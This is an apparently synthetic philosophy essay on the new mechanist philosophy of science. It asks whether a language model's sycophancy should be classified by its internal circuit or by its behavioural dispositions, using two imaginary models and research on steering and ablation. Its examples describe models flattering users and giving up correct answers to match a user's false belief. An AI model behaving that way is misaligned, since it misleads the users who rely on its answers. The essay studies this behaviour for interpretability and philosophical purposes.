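# New mechanist philosophy of science and whether an AI model's traits are defined by their mechanisms

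## What it means to ask what makes a trait the same trait

The new mechanists, a movement in philosophy of science dating from around 2000, hold that scientists in fields such as biology and neuroscience explain what a system does by finding its mechanism, the organised parts that together are responsible for it. Some of them infer from this that scientists should also classify what systems do by mechanism, splitting a category when its members turn out to work differently and merging two categories when their members turn out to work alike. The familiar examples come from human and animal psychology, and a newer one is language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. People describe these models with character words such as "honest" and "sycophantic", and researchers can now partly trace the computations that produce the behaviour. Whether sycophancy is one trait or several might then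 depend on those computations.

### Two sycophantic models

Imagine two language models, A and B, that both flatter their users and give way to their users' mistakes. A tester gives each a multiple-choice question whose right answer is helium. Both choose helium when the question comes alone, but switch to hydrogen when the user mentions believing that the answer is hydrogen. Over a thousand such questions, they give way equally often, but through different mechanisms. In A, the user's opinion enters the computation before the model has retrieved any answer and biases the retrieval towards hydrogen. B retrieves helium, as it would without the user's opinion, then suppresses it and outputs hydrogen. Do A and B have the same trait?

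The two models are imaginary, and giving each only one kind of processing is a simplification. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found evidence of both kinds in one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: a bias on retrieval when the user named a wrong answer, and apparent suppression of the right answer when the user only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"). Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, also raise the worry that equal scores can hide different causes. They point out that of two models with the same sycophancy score, one may be seeking approval and the other avoiding conflict.

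The word "sycophancy" makes the case harder to judge. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) notes that the word's ordinary sense, insincere flattery to gain favour, assumes a motive. Researchers who measure sycophancy in models usually leave motives out. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophantic agreement as a response that matches a user's false claim, and sycophantic praise as exaggerated flattery of the user, whether or not the claim is true. If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and answers 5, the reply shows both. Definitions like these don't refer to motives or processing, so they apply in the same way to A and B.

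### What there is inside a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that update it step by step. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations, and the vector that the layers keep updating is the residual stream. Some layers work on each token's vector separately, while others contain attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens and add it to the current token's vector. In Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading systems, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens (8 heads in each of 80 layers, reaching back to 100 earlier positions), and each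 link carries 128 numbers.

A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out a computation. Beckmann and Butlin give the example of a model completing "Michael Jordan plays". One attention head carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The layers there combine the two names and retrieve the sport. Another head then carries the result to the last position, where the model predicts "basketball". A's circuit has heads in its early layers that bring the user's opinion to the last position before the answer forms there. B's circuit has different heads, which detect the right answer and suppress it.

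Single numbers in a vector rarely mean much by themselves, so researchers look for directions: lines through the space of activations along which some feature of the processing varies. Vennemeyer and colleagues use a simple recipe. They collect activations from replies that show a behaviour and from replies that do not, average each group, and subtract one average from the other:

*w* = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

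Suppose a toy model's activations hold only three numbers. Two sycophantic replies give the activations (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), which average to (4, 1, 1), and two honest replies give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), which average to (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the honest average from the sycophantic one gives the direction *w*, (3, −1, 0). To score a new activation, such as (2, 1, 4), a researcher multiplies it by *w* entry by entry and adds the results: 6 − 1 + 0 = 5. The sycophantic average scores 11 and the honest average scores 1, so the new reply is slightly closer to the honest average. The new activation's largest entry, 4, doesn't affect the score because the two groups have the same average in that position.

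A score of this kind shows only a correlation. To find out whether the direction affects what the model does, researchers intervene on it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, so *h* becomes *h* + α*w*, where *h* is the activation and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. Ablation removes the direction by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along *w*, which brings the score to zero whatever it was before. In the toy model, that part is half of *w*, because the score is 5 and the squared length of *w* is 10.

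| Intervention | Activation | Score along *w* |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 4) | 5 |
| Steering, α = 0.5 | (3.5, 0.5, 4) | 10 |
| Steering, α = −1 | (−1, 2, 4) | −5 |
| Ablating the direction | (0.5, 1.5, 4) | 0 |

Researchers can ablate components as well as directions. When Chen and colleagues ablated a few of the early heads that carry the user's opinion, most of the sycophantic agreement disappeared, while the model's accuracy on plain questions hardly changed. But steering and ablation can give different results. For two of the three forms of sycophancy that Jain and colleagues studied, adding the relevant directions to a neutral run reproduced most of the behaviour, but removing them from a sycophantic run changed very little. They attribute this to the model encoding the same information in other places too. So a behaviour may not depend on a direction that can produce it.

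### Traits as dispositions

A trait, in the sense that matters for A and B, is a lasting disposition to behave in a certain way across many situations. A disposition concerns what a thing would do, even if it never does it, so a glass that nobody has struck is still fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the obvious analysis and its problems. On this analysis, a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. But good packing can keep a fragile glass from breaking when struck, which philosophers call masking the fragility. A thing can also mimic a disposition it lacks. A tough styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break if someone struck it near a person who hates the sound and tears such dishes apart on hearing it.

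Both problems have counterparts in language models. An instruction never to agree with the user might mask a model's sycophancy without removing it. A model that does not know the answer may repeat the one it has just read, which can look like sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues guard against this confusion by analysing only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman respond to masks and mimics by saying that a thing has a disposition when it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Critics have pointed out that it is hard to say how to count these cases, but the proposal allows dispositions to come in degrees, as the claim that A and B are *equally* sycophantic requires. Many dispositions also have more than one trigger. Fragile things break when struck, twisted or shaken, and a sycophantic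 model may give in when a user states an opinion, expresses doubt without giving a reason, or is clearly proud of a bad poem they wrote.

A behavior must appear in more than one kind of test to count as a trait. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) argues that a measured profile describes a model only to the extent that it reappears across items, framings and tasks. A model's description of itself is weak evidence of a trait because the model may behave differently in other tasks. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), models agreed that one should think before acting but then often recommended impulsive actions. So even if A and B gave way on a thousand multiple-choice questions, this would not establish that they have a trait. They would also have to give way in essays, arguments and requests for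 feedback.

A model's character is the organised set of its traits. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) compares it to a guitarist's style, which experienced listeners recognise in a solo they have never heard. He holds that a character must support predictions about new cases, since otherwise the word "character" only redescribes what the model has already done. He leaves open whether one mechanism or many produce a model's character.

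### Explaining a trait and classifying it

In Molière's *Le Malade imaginaire*, a candidate in a mock medical examination says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". He has named the disposition but explained almost nothing. An explanation would cite what philosophers call the disposition's causal basis, which is the property of the thing that, together with the trigger, causes the behaviour. Similarly, we can explain why A answered "hydrogen" by describing the early heads and the biased retrieval, while saying that A is sycophantic explains little.

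Both sides of the dispute can accept that the explanations for A and B differ, but it doesn't follow that the traits differ. Some things are fragile because their atomic structure is irregular and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak, yet ordinary speakers call all of them fragile. Philosophers disagree about how a disposition relates to its basis. David Armstrong held that the disposition is the basis. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson held that it is the further property of having some basis that produces the relevant behavior. Stephen Mumford took a middle position, holding that each instance of a disposition is identical with an instance of its basis, but that the disposition in general is not identical with any one kind of basis. A and B can share sycophancy if it is the property of having some suitable basis, but not if it is the basis itself.

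### The same kind and the same individual

"Same" has two senses that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on identity draws the customary distinction between qualitative sameness, which means sharing properties, and numerical sameness, which means being one and the same thing. Two copies of a novel are qualitatively the same but numerically two. The question about A and B is whether they have the same kind of trait. Saying that they share a trait doesn't imply that they are one model.

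Beckmann and Butlin ask which of the processes in a language model, if any, belong to the same mind. The candidates they consider include the model itself, a piece of hardware running it, and the model as it runs in a single conversation. They call this the individuation problem, and it is a question about individuals. Philosophers also use "individuation" for whatever settles whether two cases belong to the same kind, and answering one question does not answer the other. Loi argues that each sort of sameness can occur without the other. Another model could reproduce the character of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, without being Claude, and a single conversation could continue while the character the user had come to recognise disappeared.

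### The mechanistic and the dispositional answer

The mechanistic answer is to classify a trait by what produces it. Model A agrees with the user because a bias affects which answer it retrieves, while model B agrees because it suppresses an answer it has already retrieved. On this view, the models have different traits with similar effects, and "sycophancy" is a loose name for both.

The dispositional answer classifies a trait by the pattern of behaviour it supports, including behaviour in situations that never come up. If A and B match in that pattern, they share the trait and differ only in how they come to have it.

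This contrast is an instance of a more general one between "superficial" and "deep" accounts of a property, which the philosopher Schwitzgebel draws in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2012). A superficial account identifies having the property with a pattern in some class of surface phenomena, while a deep account identifies it with whatever causes or underlies the pattern. The two kinds of account classify things differently when the pattern and its usual basis do not occur together. A perfect physical duplicate of a cat that formed by chance from stray matter would be a cat on a superficial account, but not on a deep account that requires the right evolutionary history. Schwitzgebel does not think that deep accounts are always better or more scientific, and he allows that it may be useful to have both. For personality he favours a superficial account, on which being extraverted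 means fitting the extravert's profile well enough. The surface phenomena he includes are conscious experience as well as behaviour. Whether language models have any experience is an open question, so a dispositional account of their traits has to rely on behaviour.

Existing definitions of "trait" do not settle the question. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* treats being hot-tempered as nothing more than matching a cluster of dispositions, such as flaring up at small provocations and cooling off slowly. Other definitions sound more causal, such as an early one, quoted in *Is the concept of personality capacious enough to incorporate virtues?*, that calls traits "determining tendencies". A tendency that determines behaviour could well be an underlying cause of it.

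The more closely A and B match in behaviour, the more sharply the two answers conflict. If the models merely agree with users equally often, they may still differ in disposition. B can give way without a rival answer from the user, so doubt alone might shift it, while A would have no stated opinion to register and might hold firm. A defender of the dispositional answer could then distinguish two traits without looking inside either model. The conflict is sharpest if A and B would respond alike in every situation despite their different mechanisms. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described two systems with the same actual and potential behaviour but different information processing, and concluded that the processing bears on whether a system is intelligent. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his diagnosis and argues that what his unintelligent machine lacks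 lies in its linguistic behaviour. If A and B match as strictly as Block's systems, they share one trait on the dispositional answer but have two different traits on the mechanistic answer.

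## Mechanisms and the phenomena they explain

### Against explanation by laws

For much of the twentieth century, the standard philosophical account of explanation was the covering-law model, which made no special mention of parts. Carl Hempel and other logical empiricists held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and initial conditions. But some valid deductions don't explain their conclusions. If a flagpole's shadow is 10 metres long and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, the pole must be 10 metres high, but the shadow doesn't explain the pole's height. Likewise, a falling barometer lets people predict a storm but doesn't explain it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives both cases as evidence that explanation depends more on causes than on the ability to predict.

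The model also fits biology badly. According to Andersen's *A field guide to mechanisms* (2014), biology seems to lack suitable laws, so either biologists don't really explain anything or the model applies only to some explanations, mainly in physics. Even where biology has something like a law, it may only restate what needs explaining. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Explanation* (2005) gives the example of the rule that a cell makes at most three molecules of ATP, in which it stores energy, for each unit of oxygen it consumes. The process that forms ATP occurs three times in the sequence of reactions that ends in water, and this explains the ratio that the rule only describes. Bechtel and Abrahamsen also searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that contained both "protein synthesis" and "mechanism", but none that contained both "protein synthesis" and "law".

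In 1984 Wesley Salmon proposed that explaining an event means showing where it fits in the causal structure of the world. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the length, but only the first deduction explains anything, because the height helps cause the length and not the other way round. Salmon distinguished between tracing an event back to its causes and looking inside it at its components, but he said little about the components. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), filling that gap became a main concern of the new mechanists.

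### Three definitions

Stuart Glennan's 1996 definition of a mechanism was arguably the first. Machamer, Darden and Craver offered another in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), and Bechtel and Abrahamsen later offered their own.

| | What a mechanism consists of | How the parts bring about change | What the whole does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glennan (1996) | A complex system of parts | They interact according to direct causal laws | Produces a behaviour |
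| Machamer and colleagues | Entities and activities | The entities engage in activities, such as binding | Produces regular changes, from set-up to finish |
| Bechtel and Abrahamsen | A structure with component parts and operations | The parts perform or undergo operations | Performs a function |

Machamer and colleagues objected to Glennan's reliance on laws, since no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. They also thought that describing interactions left out the activities that produce the change. In 2002 Glennan replaced the laws with generalisations that need to hold only across a range of changes to the parts. Bechtel and Abrahamsen worried that fixed start and finish conditions encourage people to think of mechanisms as linear, even though a mechanism inside a larger one responds to it continuously.

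Many mechanists have since adopted a looser definition, on which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. This definition does not require regularity, because some mechanisms work only once, or function, because some, such as the erosion of a riverbank, serve no purpose. It still requires organisation. A clock will probably stop if two of its parts are swapped, whereas swapping two similar grains in a sandpile does not change the pile's mass, which is just the sum of the masses of its grains.

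Model A, which gives way to users because their opinions bias its retrieval of an answer, has a mechanism in this sense. The parts include its early attention heads, whose activity is to carry the user's opinion forward. Their organisation matters because the opinion has to arrive before the answer forms. All three original definitions would fit Model A about equally well, and they would also fit Model B, which retrieves the right answer and then suppresses it.

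### What led to a phenomenon and what makes it up

Both of Salmon's kinds of explanation apply to episodic memory, the memory of particular events in one's life. An etiological explanation gives a phenomenon's causal history, so an explanation of how children develop episodic memory may cite the growth of the hippocampus and the child's exchanges with parents. A constitutive explanation of how people encode such memories describes the working parts of the system and how they act together.

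An etiological explanation of A's sycophancy would describe the training that produced it, while a constitutive one would describe the circuit at work when A gives way. Different training might leave two models with the same circuit, and their traits would then count as different if classified by history but the same if classified by circuit. The cat that forms by chance from stray matter raises the same issue, since it has a cat's constitution without a cat's history. When someone proposes to classify traits by what produces them, it is therefore worth asking whether they mean the training or the circuit. The contrast between A and B is constitutive because it concerns what happens inside each model between the user's remark and the wrong answer.

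### How a roundworm backs away

Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), illustrate constitutive explanation with *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm that backs away when touched on the head. Neuroscientists have mapped all of its neurons and their connections to one another and to the muscles, so they can follow the response from beginning to end.

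The sensory neurons ALML and ALMR turn the mechanical stimulus into an electrical signal. Neurotransmitters such as glutamate help carry the signal through intervening networks to VA and DA motor neurons, which act on the muscles so that the worm moves backwards. Mechanists write *S* for the whole system and ψ for its activity, and *X* for a part and φ for what that part does. Here *S* is the worm and ψ is its backing away when touched.

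| Level | What acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The phenomenon | The worm (*S*) | Backs away from a touch on the head (ψ) |
| Its components | Neurons and muscle cells (the *X*s) | Signal and contract (the φs) |
| Their components | Ion channels and ions | Open and close; diffuse |

Levels in this sense depend on what is part of a given mechanism, not on size alone. A cell that plays no role in the response is smaller than the worm, but it isn't at a lower level of this mechanism. The touch and the backward movement are the mechanism's input and output, so they aren't at a higher or lower level than it.

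The lower level also doesn't cause the higher one. The touch causes the sensory neurons to signal, and their signalling causes the muscles to contract. But the signalling doesn't cause the worm's whole response, because it is part of that response, and Craver and colleagues hold that a cause must be distinct from its effect. They quote David Lewis, who pointed out that speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause one to speak the first half of it. By the same reasoning, the biased retrieval in A causes the word "hydrogen" to appear but doesn't cause A to give way, because it is part of A's giving way.

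A component's activity can be the next phenomenon to explain. Machamer and colleagues give such an explanation for depolarisation, the change in voltage that occurs when sodium enters a neuron through channels in its membrane. A spreading change in voltage repels positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped part of the channel, which rotates, and a pore opens. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein then bend into the pore, where their charges make it selective for sodium, and sodium ions flow in. Molecular biologists usually stop at about this point and don't go on to the quantum mechanics of chemical bonds. Machamer and colleagues call this "bottoming out" and add that the stopping point varies with the field and may change over time.

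### Picking out the phenomenon first

Craver and colleagues, like other mechanists, hold that a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon. Some mechanists call this principle Glennan's Law. On this view, there are mechanisms of the things that a worm or its nervous system does, but no mechanism of the worm or the nervous system itself. Even a stopped clock has working parts only because people think of it running and ask which parts contribute to that.

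The principle matters because the phenomenon determines where the mechanism's boundaries lie. An intake valve belongs to the mechanism by which an engine runs, and it may also belong to the mechanism by which the engine makes a noise, but different facts about the valve matter in each case. Similarly, the early attention heads that Chen and colleagues ablated seem to matter when the model gives way to an opinion, but hardly at all when it answers without having been offered one. To apply Craver's test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism, which he called mutual manipulability, a researcher checks whether changing the part changes the phenomenon and whether changing the phenomenon changes the part, and so already has a phenomenon in mind.

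This is a problem for anyone who hopes to classify traits by mechanism. Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether models A and B have the same trait by comparing their mechanisms. She must first decide which phenomenon or phenomena she is explaining, and that decision already classifies what the models do. If she looks for the mechanisms for giving way to a user's mistake, she has counted what the two models do as one phenomenon, and she finds that it has two mechanisms. If she instead looks for the mechanism of biased retrieval in A and the mechanism of suppression in B, she has two phenomena, but only because she described them as two at the start.

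Facts limit which phenomena researchers can choose to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mechanisms says that a phenomenon must exist, unlike witches, and must stand up to further investigation. Once researchers have chosen one, the facts determine which parts are relevant to it. The entry treats this mixture of researchers' interests and objective facts as something like the default view among mechanists. But "giving way to a user's mistake", "biased retrieval" and "suppression" all pass these tests, since they all happen in A or B. The tests therefore don't determine which of the three to choose.

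### Reconstituting the phenomenon

Mechanists can reply that researchers can revise their first description of a phenomenon. In Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the search for a mechanism begins with a provisional description. Researchers then try to locate the mechanism within the system and divide the phenomenon into simpler operations. This work may show them that they had misdescribed the phenomenon, and they then revise the description. Bechtel and Richardson call this reconstituting the phenomenon.

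Their chapter on the idea deals with genetics, where eye colour in fruit flies is a good example. Geneticists had linked genes to visible characters such as eye colour, and asked how a gene produces such a character. The National Academies' *George Wells Beadle*, a memoir of the geneticist, describes how work on eye colour suggested to him that genes control a series of chemical reactions, which led to the idea that each gene controls one enzyme. Geneticists could then ask how a gene controls a single reaction. The mutations vermilion and cinnabar both leave a fly with bright red eyes, but they block different steps in making the same brown pigment.

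Revision can also make a phenomenon more abstract. *Reconstituting phenomena* describes phenomena as "moving targets", which scientists redescribe either by moving down to organised parts or by moving up to something more abstract. A researcher who finds two mechanisms behind A and B could move down and study biased retrieval and suppression separately. She could also move up and study any case in which a social cue overrides an answer the model would otherwise give, which would keep A and B together and perhaps bring in other behaviours.

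I think reconstitution works much better as a reply to the circle in discovery than to the circle in justification.

The first description of a phenomenon only has to be good enough to begin a search, and later findings can correct it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes inquiry as moving in a large circle, in which researchers adjust their ideas about the whole and their ideas about the parts to fit each other.

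It is harder to justify reconstituting a phenomenon. Suppose that studying A and B leads the researcher to split "giving way to the user" into two phenomena. She may have gone back to the behaviour and noticed a difference she had missed, such as in how the models respond when a user expresses doubt without giving a reason. In that case, the dispositional answer also allows the split, and knowing the mechanisms only helped her find the difference. If she splits the phenomenon without finding a difference in behaviour, she is assuming that different parts are enough to make a different kind of phenomenon. That assumption is the point in dispute, and reconstitution gives her no independent reason to believe it.

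Interventions inside the models complicate this a little. Ablating A's early heads might stop it giving way, while ablating the corresponding heads in B might do nothing. The two models would then behave differently under some conditions, which might count as a difference in disposition. But if a trait's pattern includes responses to every possible change to the model's insides, almost every difference in mechanism will also count as a difference in disposition, and the two answers will rarely disagree. A defender of the dispositional answer would more naturally limit the pattern to responses to users and tasks, but would then need to justify that limit.

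### Different mechanisms and different kinds

None of this counts against mechanism as a theory of explanation. A mechanist can explain A and B by different circuits and still count sycophancy as one trait, just as a geneticist can count the bright red eyes of vermilion and cinnabar flies as one eye colour.

An etiological explanation, which cites an event's past causes, does not by itself settle what kind of event it is. If lightning starts one house fire and faulty wiring starts another, the fires have different explanations, but nobody concludes from this alone that they are different kinds of event. An insurer might have good reason to classify them separately, but that reason would come from the insurer's purposes, not from the theory of explanation. It is hard to see why identifying a thing's components should automatically settle what kind of thing it is when identifying its causes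 does not.

Machamer and colleagues distinguish mechanisms by their entities and activities, their start and finish conditions, and their functional roles. It doesn't follow that the phenomena these mechanisms explain divide in the same way. A and B could start from the same question and the same mistaken user, finish with the same wrong answer, and differ only in what happens in between. Andersen stresses that new mechanism is anti-reductionist. Connecting a higher level to a lower one doesn't eliminate the higher level, so a mechanist can keep a category such as sycophancy after learning that it has several mechanisms.

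To infer different traits from different mechanisms, a mechanist needs a further premise, the rule that scientists should split a kind when its members have different mechanisms. Mechanists disagree about how much this rule can settle. Craver, who co-wrote the 2000 definition, later critically examined the idea that scientists can identify kinds by their underlying mechanisms. He and two colleagues have also argued that causal structure permits more than one legitimate way of dividing the world into kinds.

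## How to test which parts belong to a mechanism

Classifying a trait by its mechanism requires knowing which parts belong to that mechanism. When model A gives way to a user, many of its attention heads are active. Some carry the user's opinion to the place where the answer forms, others only help to keep the reply grammatical, and a few might register the opinion without affecting anything. Biologists face the same problem with organs. In *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, Couch gives the example of the eye, where rods and cones help to discriminate colours but drifting waste products do not, so only the rods and cones are constitutively relevant to colour discrimination.

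### Mutual manipulability

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver based a test for constitutive relevance on two kinds of experiment that neuroscientists already combine. They interfere with a part and observe the whole, or they set the whole going and observe the part. As before, *S* is the whole system and ψ its activity, while *X* is a candidate part and φ is what that part does. To establish that *X*'s φ-ing is constitutively relevant to *S*'s ψ-ing, it is enough to show three things:

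1. *X* is part of *S*.
2. Under the conditions that the explanation concerns, some change to *X*'s φ-ing changes *S*'s ψ-ing.
3. Under the same conditions, some change to *S*'s ψ-ing changes *X*'s φ-ing.

Suppose that *S* is model A, ψ is giving way, *X* is an early head and φ is carrying the user's opinion. The head passes the test because it is part of the model, silencing it makes the model give way less often, and getting the model to give way, by adding an opinion to the prompt, makes the head more active.

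Craver stated the two manipulations more exactly:

- (CR1) If an ideal intervention sets φ to the value φ₁, then ψ takes the value *f*(φ₁).
- (CR2) If an ideal intervention sets ψ to the value ψ₁, then φ takes the value *g*(ψ₁).

Here φ₁ is a particular level of the part's activity, and ψ₁ is a particular level of the whole's activity. The function *f* gives the whole's activity for each setting of the part, and *g* gives the part's activity for each setting of the whole. If φ₁ is silence, and the model gives way on 10% of questions when the head is silent, then *f*(φ₁) is 10%.

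The idea of an ideal intervention comes from James Woodward's theory of causation, on which one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way changes the second. An intervention *I* on a cause *C* with respect to an effect *E* is ideal if *I* causes *C*, overrides *C*'s other causes, affects *E* only through *C*, and is statistically independent of anything that affects *E* by a route that bypasses *C*. For example, turning a barometer's needle by hand is an ideal intervention on the needle with respect to a storm, but lowering the air pressure is not, because the pressure also affects the storm without going through the needle.

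Craver wanted both manipulations because one alone can mislead. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, cite his example of blood flow in the brain, which rises when people perform a cognitive task. Preventing the rise doesn't stop them from performing the task, so Craver excluded blood flow from the mechanism. By the same reasoning, he would exclude a head that copies the user's opinion to a place where nothing uses it.

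His official rule was more cautious. It let researchers call a part irrelevant only if *neither* manipulation worked, which leaves blood flow undecided. Baumgartner and Casini take his actual verdict as a sign that he treated the test as necessary as well as sufficient. Craver and colleagues insist that he meant the test to be only sufficient.

### The objection from changing whole and part together

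In 2016 Baumgartner and Gebharter argued, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, that nobody could ever carry out the intervention that CR2 requires. In a relay race, for example, an ideal intervention on the team's total time with respect to one runner's time would have to affect the runner's time only by way of the total. But the total is the sum of the runners' times and doesn't cause them, so nothing can affect a runner's time by way of the total. Anything that changes the total, such as a headwind, must change at least one runner's time, and it does so by a separate route.

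The same holds for mechanisms, given two assumptions that most mechanists accept. The first is that the whole's activity (ψ) supervenes on its parts' activities (φs), meaning that ψ cannot change unless at least one φ does. The second is that parts and wholes don't cause each other. Any cause of ψ then also causes a change in some φ by a separate route. Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The touch is a common cause of the plant's movement and the release of potassium ions in its cells, so it isn't an ideal intervention on the movement with respect to the ions. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed because it changes several things at once.

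The objection doesn't apply to CR1, since a researcher can change a part without changing the whole. But the test also requires CR2, and if CR2 can't be met, nothing can pass. In that case, no mechanism has any constituents if passing is necessary for being one, and the test can't identify any if passing is merely sufficient.

Some philosophers have responded by giving up an assumption. Bert Leuridan accepts that constitution is a kind of causation, and so accepts loops in which parts and wholes cause each other at the same time. Woodward relaxed his definition of an intervention so that intervening on a whole may also change what the whole depends on. Baumgartner and Gebharter found that this change alone brings the loops back, and they added a condition about time to remove them. But if every intervention on the whole also acts directly on its parts, the intervention alone can explain why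 the whole and its parts change together, and the experiment gives no evidence that the parts make up the whole.

Another response is that researchers manipulate stages, or temporal parts, of a phenomenon instead of the whole, as Krickel proposed in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* (2018). On this proposal, an early stage of a mouse's swim through a maze could cause activity in the mouse's hippocampus without the whole swim acting on one of its own parts.

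### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues also use time to repair the test. They represent ψ-ing as a process that begins with an input, ψᵢₙ, and ends with an output, ψₒᵤₜ. For the roundworm, these are the touch and the backward movement. For model A, they are a prompt that contains the user's mistaken opinion and the wrong answer. A researcher then never has to intervene on the whole, only on its input or on a part. Four conditions are jointly sufficient for *X*'s φ-ing to be constitutively relevant:

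| Condition | What the researcher does | What she must find | In on/off terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR1i (blocking) | Starts ψᵢₙ while preventing or inhibiting *X*'s φ-ing | ψₒᵤₜ changes or fails to occur | ψᵢₙ = 1 and φ = 0 give ψₒᵤₜ = 0 |
| CR1e (stimulation) | Stimulates *X*'s φ-ing | ψₒᵤₜ occurs | φ = 1 gives ψₒᵤₜ = 1 |
| CR2* (observation) | Starts ψᵢₙ and detects ψₒᵤₜ | *X*'s φ-ing occurs too | ψᵢₙ = 1 with ψₒᵤₜ = 1 comes with φ = 1 |
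| Matching | Compares φ across the experiments | The same kind of activity, in overlapping ranges | (none) |

She would test an early attention head in A by silencing it when the user states an opinion, activating it when the user states none, and recording its activity while the model gives way as usual.

Matching rules out experiments in which researchers use one word for two different activities. Suppose a neuron fires in rhythmic bursts when a hair brushes the worm's head, but the experimenter makes it fire at a steady 80 spikes per second. Both count as "activation", but the steady firing may have effects that the bursts don't. Extreme values cause a similar problem, because overstimulation can kill the neuron, while the brush of a hair can't. A researcher who steers a language model runs this risk if she pushes its activations beyond the range that prompts produce.

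Couch argued in 2011 that mutual manipulability describes the evidence for constitutive relevance, not the relation itself. Craver and colleagues now treat matched experiments as the evidence and causal betweenness as the relation. On their account, *X*'s φ-ing is constitutively relevant to ψ-ing when ψᵢₙ helps to produce the φ-ing and the φ-ing helps to produce ψₒᵤₜ.

They present the four conditions as sufficient but not necessary, partly because mechanisms need stable structures. A bicycle's bottom bracket, for example, holds the spindle that joins the pedal cranks. Without it, pedalling can't move the bicycle, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and no change to the bracket makes the bicycle move. The bracket therefore fails the stimulation experiment, although they think it belongs to the mechanism. A language model's learned weights are similar because the circuit depends on them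 but no prompt changes them.

### Baumgartner and Casini's reply

Baumgartner and Casini accept that the repaired test no longer requires impossible interventions, but they argue that it abandons the original's purpose. Craver wanted constitution to be a relation distinct from causation, whereas the new experiments only find causes that lie between an input and an output. For example, tapping the worm's head changes the input, not how the worm responds to taps. Changing how it responds would require something like rewiring its brain.

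Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the repair reduces constitution to causal mediation, but thinks that mechanistic explanation does not need a separate relation of constitution. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, reaches a similar conclusion but worries that it would eliminate higher levels. A neuron's firing has its own input and output, so one could replace it with the molecular events in between, then replace those in turn, until only a single chain of fundamental events remained and all higher levels were just labels for stretches of it. To keep the levels, he proposes that researchers intervene and measure with techniques suited to each level, such as an electrode for a neuron, then combine the causal results into a model with several levels, using what they know about where and when each activity occurs.

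Whether constitution reduces to causation matters little for finding A's circuit, but it matters more for classifying traits by their constituents. If the constituents are simply the causes between the prompt and the reply, anyone who classifies traits this way needs to explain why those causes should define the trait when earlier ones, such as training, do not.

The new test also cannot rule anything out. Blood flow fails the blocking experiment, but a failure doesn't show whether something belongs to the mechanism. So the test couldn't show that a researcher's account of A's circuit included heads that do nothing in it.

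Baumgartner and Casini's third complaint is that "causally between" has no clear meaning. It could mean only that a causal path runs from the input through the part to the output. Observation plus either blocking or stimulation would then be enough, and Matching would serve no purpose. It could instead mean that a process actually carries influence along the whole path. Matching then has a purpose, but they construct a case in which a part meets all four conditions and no influence passes through it. In their case, the input can affect the output through two intermediate parts, Φ and Ω, and a background condition takes one of three values.

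| Background | Experiment on Φ | Result | Why no influence passes through Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₁ | Block Φ with the input on | The output stops | Φ is on whether or not the input is |
| δ₂ | Stimulate Φ | The output occurs | The input doesn't affect Φ |
| δ₃ | Turn on the input and observe | Φ and the output are both on | The output responds only to Ω |

The case works only because each experiment takes place against a different background. Φ would not pass all three against any single background, so requiring a fixed background would rule the case out. Craver's 2007 wording already suggested this requirement, since it tied both manipulations to the conditions that the explanation concerns. A researcher should therefore use the same kind of prompt in all her experiments on an attention head.

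The bicycle bracket suggests a looser meaning, on which a part counts if it lies on the path or affects how the path works. Gravity and oxygen would then count too, because they affect how a cyclist's pedalling works. Craver and colleagues can't exclude them by admitting only parts of the bicycle, because they no longer treat the phenomenon as something a whole object does. This objection seems stronger than the one based on shifting backgrounds, because no small addition to the experiments would answer it.

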